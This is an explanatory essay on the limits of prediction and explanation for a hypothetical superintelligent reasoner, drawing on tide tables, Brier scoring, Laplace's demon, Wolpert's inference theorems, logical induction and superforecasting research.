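# How much better than humans a superintelligent reasoner could predict and explain

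## What it means to predict or explain better than a person

A superintelligent reasoner is a hypothetical mind that reasons much faster and more accurately than any human but must still obey physical law and work from finite data. Writers on artificial intelligence have discussed such minds since the 1960s, mostly asking what they might do. A narrower question is how much better than people they could predict and explain events, and where that advantage would stop. Such a mind would still be uncertain about many things, unlike the intellect that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined, which knows every relevant fact and every consequence of those facts.

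### Tide tables and theories of tides

A prediction is a stated probability for something not yet observed, which anyone can score once the outcome is known. An explanation is an account of why something happens, from which one can also work out what would happen under changed conditions. The history of the study of tides shows that people can have one without the other, though the two are often expected to go together. *To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2010) describes disciplines that use statistical models almost exclusively for causal explanation and assume that a model which explains well must predict well.

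Sailors had working tide tables centuries before anyone had a correct theory of tides. Woodworth (2023), in *Tidal science before and after Newton*, describes a thirteenth-century table for London Bridge. At new or full Moon, it puts the tide 3 hours 48 minutes after the Moon's highest point, and it adds 48 minutes for each day after that. At Liverpool, a harbour-master named Hutchinson watched the tides day and night for more than twenty years, and a clergyman named Holden used four years of those observations to make tables that the historian of science Whewell calls "remarkably accurate". Some makers of such tables kept their methods secret and passed them from father to son. Their tables relied on regularities in long records, which were enough for a ship's captain.

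William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, gave the practice a mathematical basis in 1872. His harmonic method treats the height of the water at a port as a sum of regular waves with fixed frequencies, including 1.93 cycles a day from the Moon, 2.00 from the Sun and 1.90 from the oval shape of the Moon's orbit. The size and timing of each wave come from the port's record, and adding the waves gives the tide for any future date. The method "required no understanding of hydrodynamics", according to the National Oceanography Centre's *The importance of tides*. But it relied on theory for the frequencies, which came from astronomy and Laplace's work on the ocean, so Holden's tables are the purer case of prediction without explanation.

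Isaac Newton, by contrast, could explain the tides but not predict them at a given port. In 1687 he explained the force behind them as the gravity of the Moon and Sun. We can use his account to work out what would happen in conditions nobody has seen, such as how much weaker the pull would be if the Moon were twice as far away. But a captain could not use it to work out when to enter Liverpool, because Newton left out the land masses and the way each ocean basin sloshes at its own rate. Cambridge University Press notes, in introducing a textbook on tides, that the irregular shapes of the oceans rule out a purely mathematical treatment. Laplace wrote down the equations for the moving water in 1776, but nobody could solve them fully until digital computers arrived.

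The two kinds of knowledge fail under different conditions. If engineers built a dam across the estuary, Holden's tables would immediately become inaccurate, and nothing in them would help anyone correct them. A theory fails when it is false or when the person using it can't complete the calculation. Galileo's theory attributed the tides to the Earth's rotation and its motion around the Sun. It implied one high tide a day, although most coasts have two, and he held to it for years even though Kepler had pointed out the problem.

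### The ways one reasoner can surpass another

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished speed superintelligence from quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes a speed superintelligence as one that does what a human mind does, only much faster. A quality superintelligence carries out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot. The guide compares the distinction to baking, where one baker can beat another by making a cake faster or by making a better cake.

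Speed is the easiest advantage to quantify. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reprints Bostrom's example of a human mind copied onto hardware that runs it ten thousand times faster. That mind would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The lower figure has a rough basis in hardware. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire at most a few hundred times. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies) calculates that a factor of about 10,000 would remain even if imitating one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations. This only illustrates the scale, because nobody knows how many operations imitating a spike would take.

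Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, doubted that speed alone would be enough. He called fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a dog's mind, sped up until it had lived through a thousand years, would have arrived at a single human insight. Speed also doesn't give a mind more observations, though it lets the mind think far longer about each one than a person can. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed that must wait a day for the result of an experiment waits 27 years by its own clock.

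Other advantages have little to do with speed. One is accuracy. A reasoner who gets each step right 99% of the time, and never catches a slip, reaches a sound conclusion in a hundred-step argument only 37% of the time; at 99.99% per step, the figure is 99%. Another is working memory, which in humans holds about four or five items at once, according to Bostrom's list of machine advantages in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He suggests that a mind with much more room might directly grasp relationships that people have to work through piece by piece. The list also includes data, since a machine could take in readings from millions of added sensors.

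The last advantage is the range of hypotheses a reasoner considers, which is easy to overlook because people don't notice when their own range is too narrow. Galileo failed to explain the tides even though he thought quickly and had enough evidence. Observers had linked the tides to the Moon since antiquity, but he dismissed the Moon as a cause, and no amount of careful reasoning about the remaining options could have led him to the answer.

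Some of these advantages can help produce others. Bostrom expects that any of his forms of superintelligence could eventually develop the rest, since a fast mind, for example, can use its extra time to design better methods of thought. Better methods can greatly improve performance. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Sotala (2012) cites a production planning benchmark on which computers became 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and improved algorithms for about 43,000. Data is harder to gain this way, because someone usually has to collect it, and thinking faster doesn't speed up the events being observed.

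### Scoring a probability

Judging whether one reasoner predicts better than another requires a score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 (0.3 squared) if the event happens and 0.49 (0.7 squared) if it does not.

Now take an event whose true chance is 70%, such as drawing a red ball blind from a well-shaken bag of seven red and three white. Someone who says 70% every time pays 0.09 on seven draws in ten and 0.49 on the other three, which averages 0.21. Someone who says 90% every time pays only 0.01 on the seven but 0.81 on the three, and averages 0.25. In general, if the true chance is $p$ and the forecaster always says $q$, the average score is

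$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The second term on the right is the penalty for misstating the chance, and it is zero when $q$ equals $p$. The first term does not depend on $q$. When $p$ is 70%, it is 0.21, and nobody who knows only that chance can get a lower average score, however clever they are. A person who always says 100% scores a perfect zero when the ball is red, but averages 0.30 over many draws.

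Brier devised the score at the US Weather Bureau (*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, 1950) because other schemes gave forecasters a reason to announce something other than what they believed. His version adds the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are double those given here. In his worked example, it rained on three days out of ten. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every day would have scored 0.21, and forecasting 20% would have scored 0.22. The actual forecasts scored lower, about 0.095, because the forecaster could partly tell the wet days from the dry ones.

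That example also shows why calibration is only part of skill. Forecasts are calibrated when their stated probabilities match frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. The constant 30% forecast was perfectly calibrated but didn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Brier also tabulated a longer series of 85 rain forecasts with the opposite fault. Rain was more frequent when the stated probability was higher, but it followed only half of the forecasts of 80% or above. Anyone who had seen the table could have improved the next high forecast by lowering it. Some writers call a predictor epistemically efficient if no human could foresee its errors in this way.

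Explanations have no score comparable to those for predictions. The closest substitute is to work out what an explanation implies would happen if conditions changed, then change them and score that implication as a prediction.

### What more could be known

The 0.21 for the bag of balls is a limit for someone who knows only the proportions. Suppose instead that 70% of the trains at a station arrive on time, and that half of the trains come from a depot whose trains are punctual 95% of the time and half from a depot whose trains are punctual 45% of the time. A forecaster who learns which depot each train comes from can say 95% or 45% accordingly, and the average score falls from 0.21 to about 0.15 because part of what looked like chance was ignorance of the depot.

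Reducible uncertainty is uncertainty that more data, better models or more computation could remove. Irreducible uncertainty is what would remain for any physically possible reasoner with the data it could obtain. The ceiling is the best score any reasoner could reach on a given kind of question. Lower Brier scores are better, so the ceiling is the lowest attainable score. In the train example, that score is 0.15 if the depot is the last useful fact anyone could obtain, and lower if someone could also inspect the engines.

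Computation can improve a prediction without any new data. A person asked whether the ten-thousandth decimal digit of pi is even can only say 50%, even though the digit is fixed. A computer can calculate it almost at once.

Specialists in machine learning make a similar distinction between "aleatoric" uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process, and "epistemic" uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the process. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the standard view that somebody who knew the exact probabilities would have no epistemic uncertainty left and still could not say which outcome would occur. But measuring an additional feature, like the depot, can shrink uncertainty that had seemed irreducible. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) that a model with more features is harder to fit and needs more data, so some of the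 uncertainty returns as ignorance of how the new feature matters. They conclude that neither kind is an absolute notion.

The choice of model also affects which errors count as irreducible. A forecaster who fits a straight line to a curved relationship will keep making errors even with unlimited data. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes one school that counts this leftover error as irreducible and another that counts it as reducible, because a better class of model would remove it. The second usage makes sense for a superintelligent reasoner because it might be able to consider a wider range of hypotheses than a person can.

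More data does not always help. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small example. A hidden coin has landed heads or tails, and a reasoner can collect observations from two places. At the first, every observation is a fresh coin flip unrelated to the hidden coin. At the second, an observation shows how the hidden coin landed. A reasoner who uses only the first place still gives heads a 50% chance after a billion observations, for a Brier score of 0.25. One observation at the second place brings the score to zero. Whether a reasoner can reduce its uncertainty therefore depends on which observations it can make, and thinking faster does not help if it can make only uninformative ones.

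This makes the ceiling hard to locate in practice. If the best human forecasters average 0.15 on some kind of question, their record alone isn't enough to tell whether the remaining error comes from unpredictable events or from their own limits. A better score from somebody else would prove that they hadn't reached the ceiling. The lack of a better score is much weaker evidence that they had, because everyone may have missed the same fact.

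In 2016, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued that uncertainty accumulates as one looks further ahead, until "further computational power doesn't help you", and that this puts a fundamental limit on intelligence. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepted that the limits are real but replied that this does not mean humans are close to them. The two claims are compatible, since a limit can exist while people are still far below it. How far below surely differs from one kind of question to another. It is still an open question how much of the human shortfall can be reduced, and whether that would take faster thought, fewer mistakes, more memory, better hypotheses, or observations that nobody has made yet.

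## Laplace's all-knowing intellect and the claim that only complete knowledge matters

If only complete knowledge matters, the kind that Laplace's intellect has, then a superintelligent reasoner is as ignorant as humans are, and there is no point in comparing better and worse reasoners. Laplace gave the best-known description of complete knowledge, but he also valued partial knowledge a great deal.

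### What Laplace's intellect knows and computes

Laplace published his description of an all-knowing intellect in 1814, in an essay that grew out of a 1795 lecture. He writes in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902 translation) that the present state of the universe is the effect of its earlier state and the cause of the next one. He then imagines an intellect that knows, at one instant, all the forces in nature and the situation of every body. In Newton's physics, a body's "situation" must include its motion as well as its position, since a ball at a given height may be rising or falling.

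The intellect must also be vast enough "to submit these data to analysis", which means solving the equations for everything at once, from the largest bodies to the lightest atom. This requirement is separate from having the data, as Laplace's own unsolved tide equations show. For an intellect with both the data and the calculating power, "nothing would be uncertain" in the future or the past.

In Bayesian Spectacles' *Laplace's Demon*, the psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers traces Laplace's idea to Cicero, who wrote in 44 BC that anyone who could observe how all causes connect would know everything that was going to happen. Wagenmakers thinks Laplace was unusual in adding explicitly that the intellect could also reconstruct the past. Harré (1967) notes in *Pierre Simon de Laplace* that such an intellect would have no use for a theory of probability. It would correctly forecast every event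 at 0% or 100%, so its Brier score would always be zero.

Laplace says that the human mind will always remain "infinitely removed" from this intellect, but in the next sentence he says that progress towards it is what distinguishes nations and ages. His main example is a comet that terrified Europe in 1456, when people took it for a sign of divine anger. Edmond Halley later recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as a single body and predicted its return for the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun in early April 1759. It did so on 13 March. Clairaut's prediction was off by about three weeks over a 76-year orbit, although he did not know that Uranus and Neptune existed.

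Laplace also gives an example in which knowledge comes in steps. One of three urns, A, B and C, holds only black balls, and the other two hold only white ones. Someone who knows only this gives a ball from C a one-third chance of being black. Someone who learns that A is white says one half, and someone who learns that A and B are both white is certain that the ball is black. Suppose we play this game many times and pick the black urn at random each time. A player who never looks into any urn averages a Brier score of 0.22, where lower is better. One who always looks into A averages 0.17, and one who looks into both A and B averages zero. Looking only into A usually leaves the player uncertain but still improves the predictions.

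### Three versions of the claim

People can mean quite different things when they say that only complete knowledge matters.

The certainty claim, which philosophers call infallibilism, is that people know something only if they could not possibly be wrong about it. Peter Unger defended a strict version in the 1970s and concluded that people know almost nothing. He treated "certain" as an absolute term like "flat". A table with a tiny bump is not strictly flat, because something could be flatter. Similarly, a belief is not strictly certain if anyone could be more certain of anything.

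The distance claim is that every finite mind is infinitely far from complete knowledge, so differences between finite minds do not matter. Karl Popper used similar wording in a 1960 lecture, when he said that we differ in the little we know but are equal in our infinite ignorance. He meant this as a warning against trusting authorities, and he also believed that one theory could be nearer the truth than another, which the distance claim leaves out.

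The data claim is more practical. It says that as long as some of the data is missing, extra intelligence buys nothing.

### Degrees of uncertainty and degrees of error

If Unger is right about the word "know", then nobody in 1758, including Clairaut, knew when the comet would return. Some predicted dates could still be closer than others, which is what matters to an astronomer deciding when to look. Unger's comparison with flatness allows for this, because one table can be closer to flat than another.

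People sometimes argue that because scientists can't be certain of their theories, the theories are no better than guesses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and human reasoning, discussed this everyday form of the certainty claim in his 2008 essay *Absolute Authority*. He suggests that people who argue this way learned to think of belief as something an authority hands down, so any admission of doubt sounds to them like a defeat.

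In another essay, Read the Sequences' *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, he measures how far a probability lies from certainty. The method is to turn a probability $p$ into odds, $p/(1-p)$, and then take the logarithm, which gives a figure in decibels:

$$L = 10\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A probability of 50% is 0 decibels, 99% is about 20, 99.99% is 40 and 99.999% is 50. Evidence adds on this scale. If an observation is 100 times more likely when a claim is true than when it is false, it adds 20 decibels, so a claim that starts at one chance in 10,000, or −40 decibels, moves to −20, which is about 1%. Going from 99.99% to 99.999% is a tiny change in probability, but it takes 10 decibels of evidence, while going from 50.2% to 50.3% takes only about 0.02.

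Certainty lies at infinity on this scale. A reasoner who starts with any doubt could reach it only by observing something that could not have happened if the claim were false, and would have to be certain of that impossibility too. Yudkowsky also proposes that 0 and 1 should not count as probabilities. The standard theory gives probability 1 to the full set of possible outcomes, and he accepts that mathematicians would have to derive some theorems again without that rule. His argument about evidence does not depend on this proposal. If no finite amount of evidence produces certainty, then certainty is useless for telling good reasoners from bad ones.

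The same scale shows what is wrong with the distance claim. Forecasters at 20 and 50 decibels are both infinitely far from certainty, but that doesn't make them equally accurate. If both are calibrated, the first is wrong about once in 100 times and the second about once in 100,000.

Isaac Asimov's 1989 essay *The Relativity of Wrong* used the shape of the Earth to show that some wrong theories are closer to the truth than others. People who thought the Earth was flat were wrong, and so were people who thought it was a perfect sphere. Asimov compared the two errors by asking how far the surface curves away from a straight line over one mile. The figure is zero on a flat Earth and about 8 inches on a sphere of the Earth's size. The real Earth bulges at the equator, where its diameter is 12,755 kilometres, against 12,711 from pole to pole, so the true figure varies by place from 7.973 to 8.027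 inches. Satellite measurements later revealed an asymmetry between north and south, which changes the figure by millionths of an inch.

The difference between these errors matters in practice. The Earth's surface drops below a straight, level line by an amount that grows with the square of the distance, reaching about 67 feet over ten miles. A canal builder who assumed a flat Earth would be off by the full 67 feet, while one who assumed a sphere would be off by less than 3 inches. In *The Fallacy of Gray* (2008), Yudkowsky named the mistake of concluding that all greys are the same shade because nothing is perfectly white or black.

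Popper's remark is partly true. If there are infinitely many facts, any finite mind, even a superintelligent one, knows only a vanishing fraction of them. But a captain entering Liverpool needs to know the time of high water there to avoid running aground, and he doesn't need to know anything about other galaxies.

### When partial knowledge pays

The value of partial knowledge depends on what a reasoner can do with it. In a series of bets at even odds, a right answer wins one unit and a wrong answer loses one. A reasoner who is right 80% of the time gains an average of 0.6 units per bet (0.8 won minus 0.2 lost), while an omniscient reasoner gains 1 and a person guessing at random gains 0 on average. In these bets, being right 80% of the time is therefore worth 60% as much as omniscience. Over a thousand bets, the 80% reasoner would finish about 600 units ahead, give or take about 25.

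A reasoner who is right with probability $p$ gains $2p-1$ per bet on average. Each extra percentage point of accuracy adds 0.02, including the last one before certainty. If only complete knowledge mattered, the gain would stay at zero until accuracy reached 100% and then jump to 1.

Knowledge is sometimes worth almost nothing until it is nearly complete. Suppose a safe opens only to a random 128-bit key, a string of 128 zeros and ones, and allows a single try. A thief who learns 64 of the bits cuts the number of possible keys from about $3.4\times10^{38}$ to about $1.8\times10^{19}$. This improves the thief's chance of opening the safe by a factor of about 18 billion billion, but the chance is still only about one in 18 billion billion. Even if the safe held a billion dollars, the expected gain would be far less than a cent. With 120 bits the chance would be one in 256, and with 127 it would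 be one half, so nearly all the value lies in the last few bits.

That result depends heavily on the thief having only one try, which makes knowing 64 of the bits nearly worthless. The same knowledge is decisive under looser rules. If the thief can test keys freely, a machine that checks a trillion keys a second will get through the remaining $2^{64}$ in about seven months. Without the 64 known bits, it would need about ten billion billion years. If the safe clicked whenever a single bit was right, the thief could find the remaining bits in at most 64 tries.

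Partial knowledge is valuable when the benefit rises gradually with accuracy, or when a reasoner can try again and learn from near misses. It is worth little when there is one attempt and only a perfect answer counts. Even then, imperfect reasoners can differ greatly in their chance of success. If all hundred steps of a plan must be right, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.99% per step turns likely failure into near-certain success.

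Most of the predictions people care about seem to be useful even without complete knowledge. A farmer, an insurer or a doctor makes many decisions and can usually benefit from a forecast that is roughly right.

### More thought with the same data

The data claim fails whenever people already have the data they need and haven't worked out what follows from it. Laplace remarked that two people can reach different results "with the same data", especially in complicated questions. Clairaut, for example, improved on Halley's range of dates for the comet mostly through what Laplace calls "immense calculations".

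*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives a cleaner example. If someone truthfully tells you the product of two huge prime numbers, you have enough information to determine both primes, since a number has only one prime factorisation. But you still don't know them unless you can do the calculation. Most people could work out in a few minutes that 8,051 is 83 times 97, but with large enough numbers a person would never finish. Two reasoners given the same product both have complete data, so any difference in what they can find out comes from how well they calculate.

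Philosophers of knowledge have found it hard to account for the fact that deduction takes work. Wolpert explains that in some of their standard models, anyone who knows a set of facts automatically knows everything that follows from them, a consequence he calls absurd. A theory that ignored the work of deduction would make the claim that only complete knowledge matters look true, because intelligence would add nothing.

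The claim does hold for the safe. The missing 64 bits are random and unrelated to the bits the thief knows, so a superintelligent reasoner with one try would have the same chance of guessing them as a child. Most real questions fall between the prime numbers and the safe. The available data usually bears on the missing facts to some degree, and a better reasoner can infer more about them. When nothing more can be inferred from the data, only new observations help.

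### Predicting a world from inside it

A superintelligent reasoner could not have complete knowledge even if it could collect unlimited data. Laplace's intellect appears to observe the universe from outside, but a reasoner inside the universe is part of what it has to predict, and its predictions can affect what happens.

Popper argued in two 1950 papers that complete prediction is impossible because a predictor would have to predict itself. According to Takacs in a paper on prediction and free will, he derived the argument from Kurt Gödel's work in logic. Suppose that a computer has to predict its own complete state at noon tomorrow. It needs to start from a full description of its present state, but storing that description changes its memory, so the description is already out of date. Adding a correction changes the memory again. Even with a perfect description, the computer would have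 to work through all its own future operations, including the ones that produce the prediction, so it could not finish the prediction before noon.

Popper returned to the subject in his book *The Open Universe*, where he also argued that small errors in the starting data can grow. The biologist John Maynard Smith reviewed the book in the *London Review of Books* and added that no calculator smaller than the universe could hold the information that Laplace's intellect needs.

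These arguments rule out a complete prediction of one's own future, but not correct predictions about parts of it. A computer can correctly predict that its clock will show twelve at noon. A person can announce that she will have soup for lunch and then have it. Some predictions even come true because someone makes them.

Other predictions fail because making them changes the outcome. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that flashes red when someone enters the prediction "green" and green when someone enters "red". Such a box is easy to build and consistent with determinism. Yet a predictor that must enter its prediction will always be wrong, however fast it thinks and however much it knows about the past.

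Ismael asks how this can happen if the past fixes the future. She answers that only the total state of the world fixes the future, and nothing inside the world can know that state. However many facts a reasoner collects, it can't rule out that something it has missed will interfere. For example, what happens here in an hour can depend on anything now within one light-hour of us, a region that includes Jupiter. Because no signal travels faster than light, information about the present state of most of that region has not yet reached us.

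Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, considers this explanation misdirected and argues that the box shows only that nobody can make a prediction while acting to falsify it. He seems right about the box. If the predictor knows that it will press the green button, it can write "red" in a private notebook and be correct. The box falsifies only the prediction that the predictor has to feed into it. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that determinism implies that an observer outside the universe could in principle predict everything, but not that an observer inside it could. Syrakos agrees that no physical system can predict itself perfectly, so the dispute is mainly over why. Ismael's point about missing information holds with or without the box.

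### Wolpert's proof

The physicist David Wolpert found the earlier arguments too informal and described some of Popper's statements as formally meaningless. His paper *Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) offers a proof that does not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or any particular laws of physics.

He starts with the set of all possible histories of the universe. A device has a setup, which covers its program, its data and the question it has to answer, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. Both are physical facts, so each history determines them. The device can infer a quantity if, for every yes-or-no question about its value, some setup guarantees the right answer in every history containing that setup.

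Wolpert then proves that for any device there is something it cannot infer. The device's conclusion, $Y$, is $+1$ for yes and $-1$ for no, and $\Gamma$ is a quantity that equals $-Y$ in every history. To answer the question "Is $\Gamma$ equal to $+1$?" correctly, the device would need a setup that guarantees $Y = \Gamma$. But then $Y$ would equal $-Y$, which is impossible for a number that is either $+1$ or $-1$.

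The quantity may look like a trick with symbols, so Wolpert also expresses it as a question about the future. In his example, a computer will display yes or no at nine o'clock. Each possible state of the universe in which it displays yes at nine leads, by the laws of physics, to a state at noon, and $H$ is the set of those noon states. The question for the computer is whether the universe at noon will be outside $H$.

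If the computer displays "yes", the universe is in one of the listed states at nine and will be in $H$ at noon, so the answer is wrong. If it displays "no", the universe is not in a listed state. In Newton's physics two different states never evolve into the same one, so the universe will be outside $H$ at noon and the answer is wrong again. Neither running the program longer nor putting the correct answer into it helps. Wolpert's 2017 paper adds that the result would hold in a finite universe without chaos, even for agents with computing powers beyond those of any ordinary computer.

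A further theorem shows that two devices cannot both infer each other if they can be set up independently. If both could infer each other, we could set up the first so that its conclusion was guaranteed to match the second's, and the second so that its conclusion was guaranteed to be the opposite of the first's, which is a contradiction. So if two superintelligent reasoners can be set up independently, at most one of them can be sure of predicting the other.

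Wolpert also gives a version for predictions that are only probably right. He measures accuracy on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is random guessing, which for yes-or-no answers equals the average gain in the even-odds bets. For the simplest case, two devices that each have two equally likely and independent setups, he shows that the product of their accuracies in inferring each other cannot exceed one quarter. Both can reach one half, which means being right 75% of the time. If one is perfect, the other can reach at most one quarter, which means being right 62.5% of the time.

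How much Wolpert's limits restrict a superintelligent reasoner depends on the question. He says that "often they are not relevant", because people rarely need a device that can answer every possible question. He also proves that for any single quantity, including one that defeats another device, some device can infer it, though nobody may be able to build that device. His impossibility proof gives no reason to expect trouble with questions unrelated to the device's own output, such as when Halley's comet will return, since publishing a date does not change the comet's course. The proof matters most when a prediction changes what it is about, as when a public forecast of a bank failure leads depositors to withdraw their money, or when two rivals are each trying to outguess the other.

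## How human limits enter into probability estimates

Laplace's intellect would never need to give a probability such as 70%. People often do, and the number alone doesn't show why they are unsure. Suppose a political analyst puts the chance that a bill will pass on Friday at 70%. She may lack facts, because two members have privately decided how to vote and told nobody. She may lack computation, because she has every member's voting record but hasn't worked out what the records imply. She may also be making errors of judgment. She might give too much weight to a surprising defeat last month, and she might say 62% if asked again tomorrow. Finally, part of the outcome may be due to chance, meaning that nothing in the world today settles it.

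A reasoner can gather more facts, think for longer and judge more carefully, but it cannot remove genuine chance. People have long disagreed about whether genuine chance exists.

### Ignorance and objective chance

Laplace thought of probability as a measure of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* quotes his method, which is to list the cases that "we may be equally undecided about" and take the fraction that are favourable. A die has six such cases and three are even, so the probability of an even number is one half.

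Ignorance alone often doesn't determine a probability. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and we know nothing else about them. If we treat all side lengths as equally likely, the probability that a cube has sides shorter than six inches is one half. Such a cube has a volume below one eighth of a cubic foot, so if we treat all volumes as equally likely instead, the probability is one eighth.

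Quantum physics provides a different objection. Half of any large group of radium atoms decay within about 1,600 years, so a single atom has a 70% chance of decaying within about 2,780 years. On the usual account, this chance is a property of the atom and doesn't depend on what anyone knows or believes. A superintelligent reasoner and a student with a textbook would both average a Brier score of 0.21 if they made this prediction for many atoms. Some physicists defend deterministic versions of quantum mechanics. In David Bohm's version, the exact positions of particles determine when the atom decays, but no observer can learn them precisely enough to improve on the 70% estimate.

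Ismael (2009), in *Probability in Deterministic Physics*, argues that even a deterministic theory needs objective physical probabilities, which Popper held to be "incompatible with determinism". A physicist's knowledge is always compatible with infinitely many exact states of the world, which lead to different futures. The laws determine which futures are possible, but not how much confidence to place in each. An experimenter ignores the possibility that all the air in the room will gather in one corner because, although the laws allow it, it is extremely improbable. Theories also need probabilities for evidence to count against them. If two quantities always rise and fall together and a theory recognises no connection between them, the match doesn't strictly contradict the theory, because it could be a coincidence, though a very unlikely one.

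Ismael also denies that being ignorant is the same as spreading one's belief evenly. She imagines a dinner guest who thinks the meal is as likely to be sea bass on quinoa pilaf as not. This belief is evenly split, but the guest seems to know a great deal about the menu. We therefore need a standard for which options are equally likely before we can call a belief ignorant. Ismael finds this standard in how typical systems behave, which researchers can check by collecting statistics.

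Her argument seems right, but it doesn't make these probabilities irreducible. The 50% chance of heads is an objective fact about tosses that look alike to an ordinary observer. A machine that measured the coin's speed and spin as it left the hand could place the toss in a much narrower group and might correctly estimate the chance of heads at 95%, but no such measurement is available for the radium atom.

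### Uncertainty about unworked mathematics

Missing computation is easiest to study in mathematics, where the facts are fixed and nobody needs to observe anything. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. We can work out the output by thinking alone if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, but not if the output depends on a coin toss we didn't see.

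Standard probability theory doesn't allow doubt about the digit. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, then every statement, including "1 + 1 = 2", logically implies that it is a 7. A reasoner who followed the rules perfectly would therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. The theory describes a reasoner who has already worked out every consequence of what it knows.

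Garrabrant and colleagues replace this ideal with an imaginary market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one after another. The reasoner's prices are acceptable if no trader with a reasonably fast method and a limited amount to risk could make unlimited profits from them.

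Suppose the reasoner keeps setting a price of 20 cents on shares that pay $1 if a given distant digit of pi is a 7. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sells one share per digit collects 20 cents and pays out 10 cents on average. The trader's profit would grow without limit, which the rule forbids. If no fast method can predict distant digits, the price has to settle near 10 cents. A forecaster who says 10% each time gets an average Brier score of 0.09, which would fall to zero if the forecaster computed the digits first.

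Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this standard, and that it will often learn patterns among mathematical statements long before it can prove them. They call the algorithm "ultimately impractical" because it wastes computing power and most of their guarantees hold only in the very long run.

This kind of doubt also arises outside mathematics. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015), the researcher Paul Christiano remarks that any realistic agent is unsure what its own beliefs imply. The analyst has the voting records but is unsure what they imply, and a superintelligent reasoner with the same records would probably be less unsure.

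### How well people judge their own uncertainty

In a typical test of human judgment, people choose an answer to a question and state the probability that it is correct. Researchers then count how many of the answers given at 70% were right. One such question, from Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's *The Effects of Gender and Instructions* (1981), is whether the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal is longer. The canals' lengths are already settled, so chance in the world plays no part in the result.

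*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1981) reviewed the research up to 1980. Weather forecasters were well calibrated, but most other people were overconfident, and more so on harder questions. The errors were especially large when people gave ranges for unknown quantities. The ranges were supposed to miss the true value only 2% of the time, but they missed it 20 to 50% of the time.

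Practice improves calibration to some extent. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) trained people in calibration and found that the improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants were already well calibrated on some tasks before the training.

Predicting world events is harder than answering quiz questions, and some thinkers have doubted that it makes sense to give one-off events a probability. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) names Mill and Keynes among the sceptics and notes the reply that every event is unique in some way. A tournament can partly avoid this dispute by scoring people on many questions and checking whether some people consistently do better than others.

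The Good Judgment Project studied forecasting from 2011 to 2015, in tournaments sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers answered hundreds of questions, such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011 (it did not). The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them about an hour of training in probability. Each year it named the top 2% "superforecasters" and put them in their own teams.

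Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, compared forecasts made 30 days before the outcome. On 140 questions, untrained people working alone averaged a Brier score of 0.19 and superforecasters averaged 0.08. They estimate that the status quo changed in about a fifth of the cases. Someone who knew this rate and always gave change a 20% chance would have averaged 0.16, which is better than the untrained individuals did with their knowledge of the news.

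### Bias, noise and missing information

Satopää and colleagues investigated where the superforecasters' advantage came from. They explain their method with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. With no further information, the right answer is 25%, which gives an average Brier score of 0.19. A forecaster who sees the first toss has more information and can say 0% after tails and 50% after heads, which improves the average score to 0.125.

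A biased forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time says 36% in every game and has an average score of 0.20. A noisy forecaster watches an unrelated coin by mistake and says 0% or 50% depending on how it lands. These answers average 25%, so they are unbiased, but they vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome, and their average score is 0.25.

Nobody can directly observe a forecaster's bias, information or noise in a real tournament, so the researchers estimated them statistically. They estimated bias from how far forecasts missed in a consistent direction, information from how much forecasts varied with the outcomes, and noise from how much they varied for no visible reason. They attribute about half of the superforecasters' advantage over untrained individuals to less noise, about a third to less bias and the remaining sixth to more information. The training aimed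 to remove biases, but it helped people working alone almost entirely by reducing noise.

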